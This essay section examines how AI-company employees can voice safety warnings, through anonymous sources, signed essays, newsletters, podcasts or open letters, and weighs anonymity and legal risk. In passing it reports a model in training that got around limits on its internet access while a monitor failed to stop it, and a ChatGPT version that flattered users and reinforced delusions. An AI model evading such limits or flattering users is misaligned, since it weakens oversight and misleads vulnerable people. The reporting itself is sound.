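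OpenAI left a similar question open when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had told him explicitly which action got him dismissed, which is more than Korbak says he was told.

### The letter about Q*

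A claim can also pass newsroom checks and still be impossible for readers to judge. On November 22, 2023, just after Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before it removed him, warning of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve maths problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who said the letter was one factor in the board's decision.

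Reuters told readers that it had not seen the letter, that the staff who wrote it had not responded, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. The Verge, a technology news site, then reported that an unnamed person had told it the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

Readers now had two unnamed sources against one. They couldn't tell from the count whether any of the three had sat on the board, had read the letter or had only heard about it from a colleague, or which side each had taken in the fight over Altman. A former employee who posted the claim under her own name might have been just as wrong, but people could have asked her whether she had read the letter.

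Republication also made the caveats easier to miss. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *OpenAI staff warned of 'dangerous' AI discovery days before CEO fired*, with a summary that presents the letter as fact and mentions Altman's dismissal in the next sentence. Someone who read only the headline and summary would not have learned that the account came from unnamed people, and would naturally have concluded that the letter caused the dismissal.

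Altman later called the news about Q* an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the report was right about the project existing. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that the board had not fired Altman out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That is evidence against the letter having had much influence on the decision, although OpenAI wrote the summary. Nobody appears to have published the letter, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers described a danger to humanity or a promising result in arithmetic.

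### What reporting loses

Checking takes time, but former staff who publish their own warnings aren't always faster. The Journal reported the OpenAI dismissals a week before the three researchers posted anything. Its fuller story took about three more weeks, and meanwhile people argued about the case without knowing about the phone checks. A three-week delay would be far too long for a warning about a model due for release within days.

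Editors also choose which stories to run, and they tend to choose conflict. The dismissal of three researchers in one afternoon makes a better story than their worries about how models reason, although the worries matter to far more people. Korbak and his colleagues had been raising these worries for months, but many readers probably first heard of them because OpenAI had dismissed the researchers.

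Outlets then lose some of the meaning as they rewrite each other's stories, and the Journal's editors could check only their own. The headline in The Hans India attributes the dismissals to Signal chats, although OpenAI had said the chats were not the sole reason. The article also says the Journal did not reveal whom the researchers were messaging, but the Journal's report names Greenblatt.

Strict corroboration rules keep some true claims from being published, even when everyone follows them perfectly. Suppose a reporter has collected 20 claims, each from one unnamed person, and 16 are true. She finds a second source for eight of the true claims and none of the false ones, so she publishes those eight and drops the other 12, eight of which are true. If the sources had posted everything themselves, the public would have had all 16 true claims and the four false ones, with no easy way to tell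 them apart.

The claims that editors cut are often about private conversations. Only Korbak and whoever represented OpenAI in the room know exactly what he heard when he lost his job. If he had told a reporter anonymously, an editor following the AP's usual rule would have wanted a second source and probably not found one. Because he gave his account under his own name, any news organisation could print it as his claim and let OpenAI respond.

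OpenAI's new outside assessors face a stricter version of the same problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes the terms that Apollo Research, one of the four groups, announced for its two planned reports. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A newspaper doesn't need the company's confirmation to print what an employee told it. Wang worries about an earlier step in the process, that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

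## Essays, newsletters and podcasts by former staff

A former employee can get some of this scrutiny without giving her story to a reporter. If the researcher with the shortened safety test wrote an essay for a newspaper's opinion pages, an editor would question her before publication, but she would still make her own argument under her own name. On a podcast, a host would question her as she spoke. In a newsletter, only her readers would question her, though she could publish more evidence the next week.

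### Essays

Opinion editors usually ask an outside writer for her sources and cut what she can't support. They don't normally call her former colleagues to check her claims. If her former employer responds, its response tends to appear elsewhere.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on the day she left, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. That week she published a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

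Hitzig accepted that models cost a lot to run and that ads bring in money. But she worried about what OpenAI could do with what people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, which she called "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she saw a serious risk of manipulation if the company built an advertising tool on that archive. CIPPIC describes an incentive for such manipulation, in which advertisers become a second set of customers, with more money than the users, and the developer starts shaping its users to suit the advertisers.

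Readers can check that the ads exist and who sees them. The test covered logged-in adults on the two cheapest tiers, first in the United States and later in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hitzig's prediction that OpenAI will eventually misuse the archive can't be checked. Her work on pricing probably helped her make it, but her comparison with Facebook would be equally strong or weak coming from an outsider. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*, Gizmodo preferred her "real and imminent" warning to Mrinank Sharma's vaguer one. OpenAI does not appear to have answered her directly.

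Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in late 2024. The following January he announced his departure on X and called the race toward AGI "a very risky gamble", as Fortune (2025) reported. That October he wrote a far more specific essay for The New York Times. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted a shortened version as *Moral hazard*.

Sam Altman had announced on October 14 that OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems surrounding ChatGPT and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler, who had led the product safety team in spring 2021, wanted proof. That spring, his team discovered that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual stories, some involving children. Sometimes the AI had introduced the sexual content itself. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate,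 OpenAI banned erotic uses because it had no safe way to manage them and some users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots.

For much of that history, readers had to rely on Adler's word and whatever his editor had asked to see, but they could check most of his other evidence. In spring 2025 OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and it later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The week the essay appeared, the company published estimates of how many users showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies". Adler pointed out that it gave no earlier figures, so nobody could tell whether ChatGPT had become safer. He asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other harms.

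Before the essay appeared, OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would treat anyone it was unsure about as under 18. Altman had also denied that the company was retreating on mental health and said, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." Predicting ages addresses children's access to adult content, but not Adler's harder question of whether the product was safe for vulnerable adults.

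David Robinson made a broader argument in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its preparedness framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI relies too much on releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong. He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds significantly more capable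 ones.

As evidence, Robinson cited the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). Both incidents were already public, but readers couldn't check whether the company's culture had caused them. A company with an excellent safety culture can still have two bad failures in a summer. Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI prepared for launches, and an account of one rushed safety report would support his diagnosis better than the public incidents.

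OpenAI sent its answer to Bloomberg. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports the company's claims that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so that week, shelving its next Astra model after it failed internal safety tests. This counts somewhat against Robinson's description of a company that rushes from launch to launch, although he could fairly reply that nuclear engineers would have found the problem earlier.

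Adler's essay is the most useful of these to readers because he asked OpenAI to publish figures, and anyone could later check whether it had.

### Newsletters

Adler also writes a Substack newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, which Lawfare mentioned when he appeared on its podcast. Other people who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI had started newsletters before he did. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI readiness team, announced his departure on Substack in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated Brundage's exit as another sign of trouble over the company's direction.

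Brundage wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. At the end of November his former colleague Rosie Campbell used Substack to share her farewell message to staff, in which she said that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. Readers could confirm that their team no longer existed, but "not ready" and "unsettled" are judgements, and an editor would have wanted an example of each.

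A newsletter writer can add a missing example later, link to documents, publish a test's full results, and correct an earlier post when a reader finds a mistake, but nobody requires her to do any of this.

Adler's complaint about sycophancy shows why the extra room matters. He wrote in the Times that a company can check for the problem with less than $10 worth of computing power. A reader who can program a little can do a simple version of the check. She collects 200 questions on which reasonable people disagree and asks the chatbot each one twice, in separate conversations, saying once that she favours the first answer and once that she favours the second. A chatbot that ignores her opinion should give much the same answer both times.

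Suppose it switches to match her on 60 of the 200 questions, or 30%. Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so she asks every question twice more without giving an opinion. If the answer changes on 10 of the 200, or 5%, her opinion is probably responsible for most of the other switches. The whole test takes 800 short conversations. If each uses about 300 tokens (the pieces of words that AI companies charge for) and a million tokens cost $10, she would pay:

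800 × 300 ÷ 1,000,000 × $10 = $2.40

The prices and results here are invented, but the calculation makes Adler's figure plausible. It also makes his accusation more serious, since OpenAI had skipped a very inexpensive check. A newsletter can link to all 200 questions and 800 answers, which wouldn't fit in a newspaper essay, and readers who distrust the author can run the test themselves.

Outsiders can repeat the researcher's five-day test only on products that the public can use. Nobody outside OpenAI can run it on the company's unreleased models, and once a company withdraws a version of a chatbot, as OpenAI did in 2025, outsiders may no longer be able to test that version.

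### Leopold Aschenbrenner on the Dwarkesh Podcast

Podcast guests can explain themselves for hours, and hosts can ask what they mean, though some hosts press much harder than others. On The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, Adler went through his four years at OpenAI in stages and described how its commitments to safety testing had eroded. The host, who found him "very level headed and even handed", was not a sceptical interviewer.

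The interview that Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 is more revealing. OpenAI had dismissed him that April, and the public first heard about it from a single unnamed source, who told The Information he was fired for leaking (Hemmadi, 2024, *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*). Nearly two months passed before Aschenbrenner gave his side. The interview lasted about four and a half hours, and about 15 minutes of it dealt with what had happened at OpenAI.

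In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel introduced his guest as a friend and asked whether the report about leaking was accurate. Aschenbrenner said he had once written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He said colleagues did this all the time. He also said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that outsiders could not open a link to internal slides. When he pressed OpenAI to identify the secret, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for its superalignment team.

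Patel thought this sounded thin and asked, "Was there anything else to it?" Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient." After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to two or so board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said the people who fired him cited that warning as the reason they didn't just warn him again.

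Aschenbrenner also mentioned things that didn't help his case. OpenAI had accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and he admitted that he had probably been annoying about security. Patel then suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command, but immediately found it odd that staff should treat their own board as an adversary. Patel had confused the memo with the alleged leak, and Aschenbrenner corrected him.

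Patel's follow-up questions produced a much fuller account than a post would have. He still couldn't verify it, because he had heard from only one of the people involved. To do so, he would have needed the version of the document that Aschenbrenner sent out, the written warning, and someone else who had been in the room. Transformer asked OpenAI about the interview for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* and got no response.

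The company responded a month later in a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but "this did not lead to his separation". That is hard to reconcile with what he says he heard when he lost his job. OpenAI might mean that the document was the reason and the memo only made the penalty harsher, but then the memo would still have contributed to his dismissal.

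The Times also reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and stole details about its technology. Two unnamed people said executives told staff about the breach that April but did not tell the public. According to the Times, Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast.

The dates in the two accounts don't fit very well. Aschenbrenner said the incident came a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked at the company. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the breach in the Times report and informed its board before Aschenbrenner joined, according to CryptoSlate. The Times may have connected his remark to the wrong incident, or someone may have misremembered the order of events. The transcript on Patel's site also previously linked to the wrong incident, according to a footnote.

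Another of his claims later gained support. He said OpenAI had once planned to sell AGI by starting a bidding war between governments, including those of China and Russia. Patel replied, "Interesting," and then swore, according to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*. *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, a Substack post, recounts that nearly two years later The New Yorker reported, from records made at the time, that a senior executive had proposed such a bidding war and that the company had dropped the idea. Listeners in 2024 could not have known that this claim would hold up better than others.

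Patel told listeners at the start of the interview that Aschenbrenner was launching an investment firm. The interview came out with a series of his essays predicting very rapid progress in AI, and Fortune (2025) later reported that the essays became the basis of his hedge fund's strategy. He therefore had a financial reason to want people to believe his forecasts, but much less reason to invent a warning from human resources.

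### Speaking without a script

A former employee can delete a sentence from an essay before publishing it, but she can't take back an answer in a live interview. Suppose our researcher has written that testing was "too short", leaving out the figure because of her confidentiality agreement. An interviewer may fairly ask how short, and a good one is more likely to. If she answers "five days", she has disclosed the figure, and if she refuses, she may sound evasive.

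Long conversations make this worse because people relax, especially with a friend. A guest may also guess at an answer he would have looked up when writing. Other people then clip the most dramatic 20 seconds. Something similar happened to Jacob Coxon, whose talk at Stanford many people know only for his remark about "blood money". Except on live radio, some hosts will remove a passage before release if the guest asks, but it is safer to agree on that before recording.

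The same looseness can help listeners, who may hear doubts that a writer would have cut. On October 10, 2026, the NPR host Scott Simon introduced Robinson by saying that people were resigning to warn of "a danger right now to humanity". When Simon asked about near-term disasters, Robinson talked about attacks on power, water and nuclear command systems, but added that he thought his biggest worry was still "a little ways out". Simon also asked for an example of a safety rule. Robinson compared AI companies to airports, where one tired mechanic can't cause a crash, and Simon moved on without asking what the equivalent rule for an AI company would be. WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) has the transcript.

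In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), the journalist Josh Marshall gave his view of Robinson, based on a longer interview Robinson did with the Times columnist Ezra Klein. Marshall noted that Robinson was not a programmer or a product of Silicon Valley, and that he had joined OpenAI sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers. After three years there, Robinson could no longer rule out the catastrophic risks. Marshall found him a fairly reliable narrator, but wondered whether anyone could work at a company for so long without absorbing some of its assumptions about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior".

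### How much checking each form restores

| | Edited essay | Newsletter | Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who questions the author | An editor, before publication | Readers, afterwards | The host, during the conversation |
| Whether she has to explain how she knows something | Usually, for factual claims | Only if she chooses to | Only if the host asks |
| Evidence readers can examine | A few facts and links | Documents, data and repeatable tests, if she publishes them | Mostly her own account, at length |
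| The company's answer | Usually published elsewhere | Included if she asks for it and prints it | Usually published elsewhere |
| Corrections | The publication's editors decide | She decides | The host can add a note, but copies of the recording keep circulating |

A newsletter with a repeatable test may be better evidence about a product anyone can use than a newspaper story based on interviews. An essay editor is the most useful of these questioners when the claim is about what managers said in a meeting, but would probably cut a second-hand claim that a reporter would try to confirm.

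## What anonymity protects and when it fails

People who publish warnings in essays, newsletters or podcasts usually do so under their own names. If the researcher who knows about the shortened safety test asks a reporter to withhold her name, she is hiding it from her managers and their lawyers, from anyone who might hire her next, and from strangers who dislike what she said. What they could do to her depends partly on whether she still works at the company.

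| Harm | If she still works there | If she has left |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Probably her biggest worry | No longer possible |
| Loss of equity | Dismissal would cost her the unvested part | The unvested part has normally gone already, but she may need the company's help to sell the rest |
| A lawsuit | Possible | Also possible, since her confidentiality agreement still binds her |
| Blacklisting | Matters when she next looks for work | Matters immediately if she has no new job |
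| Harassment | Possible | Possible, and the company has less reason to help her deal with it |

Leaving removes the risk of dismissal but few other risks. The risk to vested equity varies by company. Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, so its former staff can sell what they own without the company's help once any lock-up (a temporary ban on insider sales after a listing) ends. OpenAI is still private, so its former staff may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

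Blacklisting is the hardest of these harms to prove. Only a few companies train the largest models, and their staff often move between them. A manager who thinks a candidate talks to reporters can hire someone else without telling her why.

### How details identify a source

The words "a former employee" hide the researcher's name, but the facts she supplies can still identify her. Suppose 200 people had access to the project, and the article mentions the launch date, the five-day test and an objection that someone raised in a meeting. Half of the 200 knew the launch date, a quarter knew that the test lasted five days, and a tenth knew about the objection. If knowing one of these facts made a person no more likely to know another, the number who knew all of them would be:

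200 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 2.5

The company would have two or three suspects, even though 20 people knew about the objection and many more knew the rest.

The groups of people who know each fact usually overlap more than this. The 20 people who knew about the objection may all have known the launch date and the length of the test too, in which case all 20 remain suspects. But the company also knows things that aren't in the article, such as who complained about the test, who opened the schedule last week and who has just resigned. One recent resignation among the 20 might be enough to convince managers that they know who wrote it.

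A company that looks for a reporter's anonymous source among the people with access to a project could easily suspect the wrong person. Someone without access could have heard about an objection to the project over lunch and told the reporter, in which case the company would be choosing among people who hadn't spoken to the reporter.

Safety teams are often small, which makes a source on one of them much easier to find. If 12 people had access instead of 200, the launch date and the five-day figure alone would narrow the possible sources to one or two (12 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1.5). OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven members when the company dissolved it. People in a group that small also know each other's opinions and favourite phrases, so they can identify a source from a quotation as easily as from a fact.

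A careful reporter may protect a researcher by leaving out the detail that the fewest people knew. If that detail is an objection made to managers, leaving it out might increase the number of people who could be the source from two or three to 25. But the article would also lose its most telling detail, which shows that managers heard the concern and went ahead anyway. Readers who find the article vague can't tell whether the source knew very little or the reporter was protecting her.

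Leaving a detail out of the article doesn't protect the researcher if the reporter has already mentioned it to the company when asking for comment, because the company then knows that somebody told him. The researcher should therefore agree with the reporter beforehand on what he may mention to the company, as well as what he may print.

### How companies look for the source

OpenAI reportedly has software that narrows down suspects this way. According to a report in The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security staff feed a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It looks for files and channels containing the published facts and shows who had access to them. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught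 anyone this way. Such a tool could cut a list of 200 people to a handful within minutes, but access records can't show which of them leaked the information.

A search of the company's systems also misses conversations on personal phones. That may be why OpenAI, while looking for the source of The Information's Astra story, asked the three safety researchers it later dismissed to unlock their phones. Signal's disappearing-message setting had erased what some of them wrote to the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt, but the investigators could still see whom they had messaged and that they had turned the setting on.

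One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had been open about his views inside the company. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal asking AI companies to avoid models whose reasoning people can't read. According to the Journal's report in the Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The leaked story was about the same subject. The investigators haven't said publicly why they questioned him, but an employee who has raised a concern internally is an obvious suspect when it appears in the press. Staff who follow the usual advice to complain inside the company first may therefore lose some of their anonymity.

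Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. The three researchers lost their jobs in the search for a leaker, and if their denials are true, the search did not find one.

The search also affected people OpenAI didn't dismiss. Tomek Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In their open letter, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", as The Hans India reports. They have an interest in saying so, but the fear is easy to understand when nobody outside the company knows exactly what the three did wrong.

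Meta has investigated leaks on a larger scale. In February 2025 it told Quartz that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A spokesperson said that leaking internal information was against Meta's policies "no matter the intent". Meta didn't disclose what the employees had leaked or to whom, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were trying to warn the public.

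### The limits of a reporter's promise

A court may order a reporter to name the researcher even if he has promised not to. Almost all American states and the District of Columbia protect reporters from having to identify their sources, either through a shield law or by recognising a similar privilege, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that supports journalists' legal rights. The protection varies from state to state, and there is no general federal shield law.

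Congress came close to passing a federal shield law for journalists in 2024. The PRESS Act would have barred the federal government from using subpoenas or search warrants to make journalists identify confidential sources, with a few narrow exceptions, as the Reporters Committee explained while the bill was pending. The House of Representatives passed it unanimously. Kennedy writes in *PRESS Act*, a post on his journalism blog, that the Republican senator Tom Cotton blocked it that December at Donald Trump's urging. The Justice Department has its own rules limiting when it may seek reporters' records, but an attorney general can change them, and Pam Bondi loosened them in 2025.

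The government may not need the reporter's cooperation to identify a source. Pew Research Center's *Americans value press freedom but differ on its limits* describes a court fight that came to light in September 2026, in which the Justice Department was seeking details of a journalist's LinkedIn interactions for a leak investigation. LinkedIn has resisted, but it never promised the source anything. A researcher who first contacts a reporter through a social network leaves a record with a company neither of them controls.

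Private parties can also ask a court for a source's name. The Los Angeles Times' *This veteran TV journalist could go to jail* (2026) follows the case of Catherine Herridge, who in 2017 reported for Fox News on an FBI investigation of the scientist Yanping Chen. Prosecutors never charged Chen. She sued the FBI and the Defense Department for leaking her records, but couldn't find out who had leaked them, so in 2022 her lawyers subpoenaed Herridge.

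The following year a federal judge ruled that Chen had exhausted every other reasonable way of finding the source, and ordered Herridge to name the person. She refused. In February 2024 he held her in contempt and fined her $800 a day, but put the fine on hold while she appealed. She lost the appeal and asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The court last ruled on confidential sources in 1972, when it held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a criminal grand jury. It has never ruled on whether a reporter must name a source when a private party subpoenas them in a civil case.

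Stern (2026) argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that the justices will endanger investigative reporting if they decline to hear the Herridge case. Chen also has a serious argument. She says the leak damaged her reputation and livelihood, and she can't prove who broke the law without knowing who the leaker was. City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism* reported that the case was still awaiting a ruling on December 2, 2026.

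An AI company could do the same by suing an unknown leaker and then subpoenaing the reporter. Its chances would depend heavily on the court. Herridge believes judges in Boston would have thrown out the subpoena years ago, and that Washington has the weakest protections. A reporter's willingness to pay also matters. Herridge has kept her promise for more than four years since the subpoena, which should reassure a source who has chosen a stubborn reporter with a supportive employer.

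For most sources at AI companies, an internal investigation is probably a greater danger than a court order. The company can search its own Slack messages without a judge's permission, and it can start the morning the article appears.

### After the name is out

Someone who has posted under her own name can't become anonymous again, because deleting the post doesn't remove the screenshots or news stories. An unnamed source can still decide to come forward later, but a company that learns she was the source of one article may start to wonder whether she was behind earlier ones.

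Jacob Coxon, the best-known former lab employee to publish a warning himself, seems to have coped reasonably well. When AFP met him outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, more than two months after his thread, its reporter wrote that the media storm had taken a toll and that he occasionally stared into space. Coxon said he felt "fine" and was more scared about the state of the world than about turbulence in his own life, according to The Standard. He now plans to work for a non-profit organisation, perhaps in safety research.

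He gave this brief account to a reporter on a strange day, and he may have felt worse than he wanted to admit. The account also comes from someone whose warning succeeded. People who named themselves, drew little attention and then struggled to find work have less reason to talk to reporters, and reporters have less reason to interview them.

An unnamed source would have avoided the ridicule Coxon faced over his "blood money" remark, since nobody could have invited the source to Stanford to ask about shares. But colleagues couldn't have vouched for the source either. Nolan thought the public support of two current Anthropic employees set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. Evan Hubinger could write that "Jacob is correct" because Coxon's identity was public.

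Coxon at least chose when to speak and what to say, but The Wall Street Journal named the three dismissed OpenAI researchers before they gave their side. Readers therefore first knew them as people accused of mishandling secrets. Balesni later wrote that it was "hard to not become cynical" after OpenAI failed to give an explanation that made sense to him. A source whom a company exposes similarly suffers most of the harm of being named, with little of the control that leads people to post directly.

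### "Pacing the Frontier"

An employee can also put her name to a warning along with hundreds of others. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later the statement had more than 1,200 signatories, and it eventually had 1,386.

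akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from launch day, counts 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The organisers put famous people at the top, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Seventy people added a public comment, which let them say something of their own without leaving the crowd.

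Signatories could withhold their names, and 267 of them, just under a quarter, did. The list shows them only as "Anonymous" with an employer, and readers can't tell from it how the organisers confirmed their employment. One common method is to send a confirmation link to a work email address. This is good evidence of employment, but it leaves a message on the employer's servers, where the employer could find it. A signatory could avoid this by showing the organisers a payslip, but the organisers would then know the signatory's name and have to keep it safe.

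An anonymous signatory from Anthropic was still fairly hard to identify from the list, because she could have been anyone at the company who hadn't signed by name. She also disclosed no details of a test or meeting, which could have narrowed the possibilities to the people who knew them. The four current OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn" anonymously in 2024 had far fewer colleagues they could be mistaken for.

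The companies' attitude also made signing safer. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints, saying that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of AI progress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A manager at Anthropic could hardly punish a junior engineer for signing something the chief executive had signed. More than 200 people withheld their names anyway, which suggests that executives' approval didn't remove every worry. Some may have feared harassment or a less friendly future employer, and others may have disliked publicity.

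The same approval limits what the letter can tell the public. Signing carried little risk for most people, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly someone felt. The request was also mild. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a call for help in building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Signatories did not have to accuse their employers of anything, and Axios notes that they acknowledged no single lab was in a position to slow down alone. The researcher could have signed the letter comfortably, but she could not have used it to tell anyone about the five-day test, because a company that helps write a letter is unlikely to leave in a complaint about its own managers.

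The list showed that concern about the pace of AI was widespread and reached the top of several companies. A single resignation or an article based on two dozen unnamed people could not have shown this as clearly. But the list gave its signers no lasting protection. Jasmine Wang signed by name as an OpenAI employee, and the company dismissed her about two months later. There is no evidence that it did so because of the letter, but signing a statement OpenAI liked didn't help her when the company began looking for a leak.

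Coxon had signed by name too, hundreds of places below Amodei, six weeks before his thread made him famous.

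## The speaker's legal exposure

Jacob Coxon took almost no legal risk when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", because the statement disclosed nothing about Anthropic's business. If a researcher revealed that her managers had cut a three-week safety test to five days, the company could sue her for breach of contract, disclosing a trade secret or defamation, whether she posted it online or told a reporter. In most cases, American whistleblower laws would protect her only if she had gone to a government agency or a manager instead.

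State law decides many of these questions. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's rules matter most, although a contract may specify that another state's law applies.

### Contracts and equity

A company that sues the speaker over a confidentiality agreement has to show that the agreement covered the information and that she disclosed it. To collect damages, it also has to prove a loss, because section 3300 of California's Civil Code ties contract damages to the harm the breach caused. It is hard to put a dollar figure on the harm from the public learning the length of one test. The company may care more about a court order against further disclosures, or about a clause that makes her pay its legal fees. California law applies a fee clause to whichever side wins, so the company would pay her fees if she won.

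A speaker hasn't broken her agreement with the company if it allowed the disclosure. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 would probably make this argument if the company sued them. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and coordinated with executives and board members when they talked to outsiders. OpenAI says they violated clear policies. A court would have to compare the written rules with what managers had tolerated before.

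Judges can also refuse to enforce a contract that hides wrongdoing. A researcher who reports a crime to the police can rely on this fairly safely. It is a less reliable defense for one who publishes a warning that a lab cut a test short, because that may not be illegal.

California places a similar limit on non-disparagement clauses. Since 2022, under section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code, most exit agreements cannot stop staff from disclosing conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful. Employers must also give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The law helps staff who have seen fraud more than those who think their employer is taking terrible but lawful risks.

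The largest sum at stake may be the speaker's equity, which a company can withhold without suing. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity at nearly $2 million and write that the law offered him little protection.

Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to demand a release in exchange for wages already due, and a former OpenAI employee could have argued that vested units are wages. OpenAI could have answered that the units were interests in a Delaware company. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who later competed with it, because they had agreed to that term. No court appears to have decided which argument wins when the former employee has only criticised the company.

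In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted stock vested had not earned it. Under that rule, Coxon would have had no claim to the Anthropic shares that had not vested when he left.

### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over misappropriated trade secrets. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it. The design of an unreleased model almost certainly qualifies. It is doubtful that the length of a safety test does, because a competitor would learn little from knowing that a test lasted five days, though the company could argue that the figure reveals its launch schedule. Embarrassing information qualifies only if a rival could also use it.

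A company can sue a researcher for disclosing a trade secret even if she never signed a contract and made no money. If she had a duty to keep the secret and knowingly disclosed it without consent, a court can order her to stop and award damages. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages and make her pay the company's legal fees. For a loss of $1 million, she could therefore owe $3 million plus fees.

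To convict someone of federal trade secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so a person who only wanted to warn the public is unlikely to be charged.

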